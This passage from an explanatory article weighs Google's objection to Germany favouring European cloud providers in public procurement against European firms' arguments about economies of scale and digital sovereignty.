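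Google gave no figures or examples to support the warning, and it would lose business under such a policy. Its argument still has some merit. The government itself writes that European alternatives can't yet fully match the large providers in range and scale. If a city had to buy a weaker service at a higher price, residents would cover the extra expense through taxes or get worse online services. A protected supplier might also have less reason to improve.

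No European supplier seems to have answered the submission directly, but many had already made the opposite case. In March 2025 a coalition of European technology companies and associations called for a formal requirement for the public sector to buy European. Their argument is about scale. If a good database service costs €100 million to develop, a provider with 1,000 customers has to recover €100,000 from each, while one with 10,000 customers needs only €10,000. The smaller provider can't match that price, so it doesn't win the customers it needs to lower its own. Large, reliable public orders could help it grow enough to do so. Private customers probably won't, since few German companies are willing to pay extra for a cloud out of foreign reach.

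The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. Google attacked an exclusive preference for European services, whereas the German government wants them "where possible" and welcomes foreign investors. The harder choice is what public money should achieve. If ministries mainly need a service that keeps working after a cut-off, they can set strict technical conditions and let Google and its partners compete. If Germany wants European companies that can develop the next generation of cloud services themselves, it will have to buy from some of them before they are as good as Google, and accept that a few never will be.
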